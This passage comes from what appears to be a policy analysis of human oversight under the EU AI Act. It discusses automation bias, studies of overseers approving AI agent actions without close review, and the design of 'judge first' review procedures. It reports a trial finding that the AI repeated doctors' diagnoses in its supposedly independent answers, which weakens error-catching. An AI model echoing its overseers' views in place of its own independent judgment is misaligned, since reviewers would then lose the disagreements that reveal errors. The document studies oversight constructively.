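Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify several weaknesses in the awareness requirement. The Act expressly places this requirement on the provider that makes the system, but the organisation using the system controls overseers' workload, training and working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act can be read as giving this organisation a similar duty, since it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Providers might also treat the requirement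 as a duty to display a notice, or encourage so much doubt that overseers reject correct outputs.

Enforcement would be difficult too. One wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, because a careful overseer can make the same mistake, and sometimes nobody knows what the right decision was. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also notes that no clear standard exists for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognise their own bias.

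The evidence that awareness improves review is weak. Sceptical instructions did not help Peters and Scharlau's participants tell good advice from bad, and experiencing failures in training helped people mainly with the kind of failure they had seen. The most favourable result comes from Skitka's experiment, where people who learned about the errors that users of automated aids make followed almost a third fewer wrong directions. The same lesson did not help them notice events that the aid had failed to announce.

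Wu and colleagues' survey gives another reason for doubt. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, since people who approve more actions without close review may run into more problems. Knowing that agents can cause harm is also different from knowing that one tends to over-rely on them. But developers who knew of the risks did not review requests more carefully as a result.

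If over-reliance comes from inattention, even overseers who know about the tendency may not notice when it is happening to them.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

An organisation could require reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's, so that even those who think highly of the system can't copy its answer.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A reviewer working alone gets 800 right, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The two will disagree on 260 questions, including 80 of the 100 the AI got wrong. On the other 20, both give the same wrong answer, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error. If the AI improves to 95% accuracy, only 10 errors go unrevealed. Because the reviewer answers alone, greater confidence in the AI can't cancel out this improvement at this stage.

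The reviewer still has to settle the 260 disagreements, and the AI is right in 180 of them. Reviewers who always kept their own answers would finish with 200 errors, while those who always deferred to the AI would finish with its 100. If a closer look settled 90% of the disagreements correctly, 46 errors would remain. Judging first shows reviewers which cases to re-examine, but their expectations can still affect how they settle them. Judging first also helps less if people and the AI tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

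*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared the two orders with 70 US doctors, who diagnosed written cases using a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group answered using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI also summarised how its reasoning compared with the doctor's.

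Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% on average. Those who judged first scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% afterwards. The difference between the final scores could be due to chance, as the margin of error runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first. This fits the earlier deepfake experiment, in which advice helped equally whether people saw it before or after making a judgment. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

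These results don't support requiring doctors to judge first as a way to raise their average score. But the AI scored 87% on its own, so its influence usually helped. The trial had no planted errors and did not report how often each group accepted the AI's mistakes, the measure that matters most for oversight. A stronger test would compare the two orders using planted errors like those in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

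Everett and colleagues also found that doctors' answers can influence the AI's. When doctors went first, the AI received their answers before giving its own. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If an AI repeats a doctor's mistake, the two will agree and nothing will prompt a closer look. Their judgments are independent only if each answers without seeing the other's answer.

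The AI Act doesn't generally require a second reviewer, but Article 14 does for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The Act doesn't require them to reach a judgment before they see the system's match. Two reviewers who each missed 40% of errors independently would together miss only 16%, but the second might add very little if both trusted the match for the same reason. In Skitka's experiment, crews of two missed about as many events as people working alone.

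Judging first also means doing the task without the AI's help, which may be practical for a diagnosis or a hiring decision but not for thousands of lines of code. The nearest equivalent for code is to decide, before the agent starts, what the result must do and how to test it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers compared the agent's code with the requirements, and 38% relied on automated tests. These checks don't depend on how much the developer trusts the agent, but they catch only the kinds of error that someone thought to test for.
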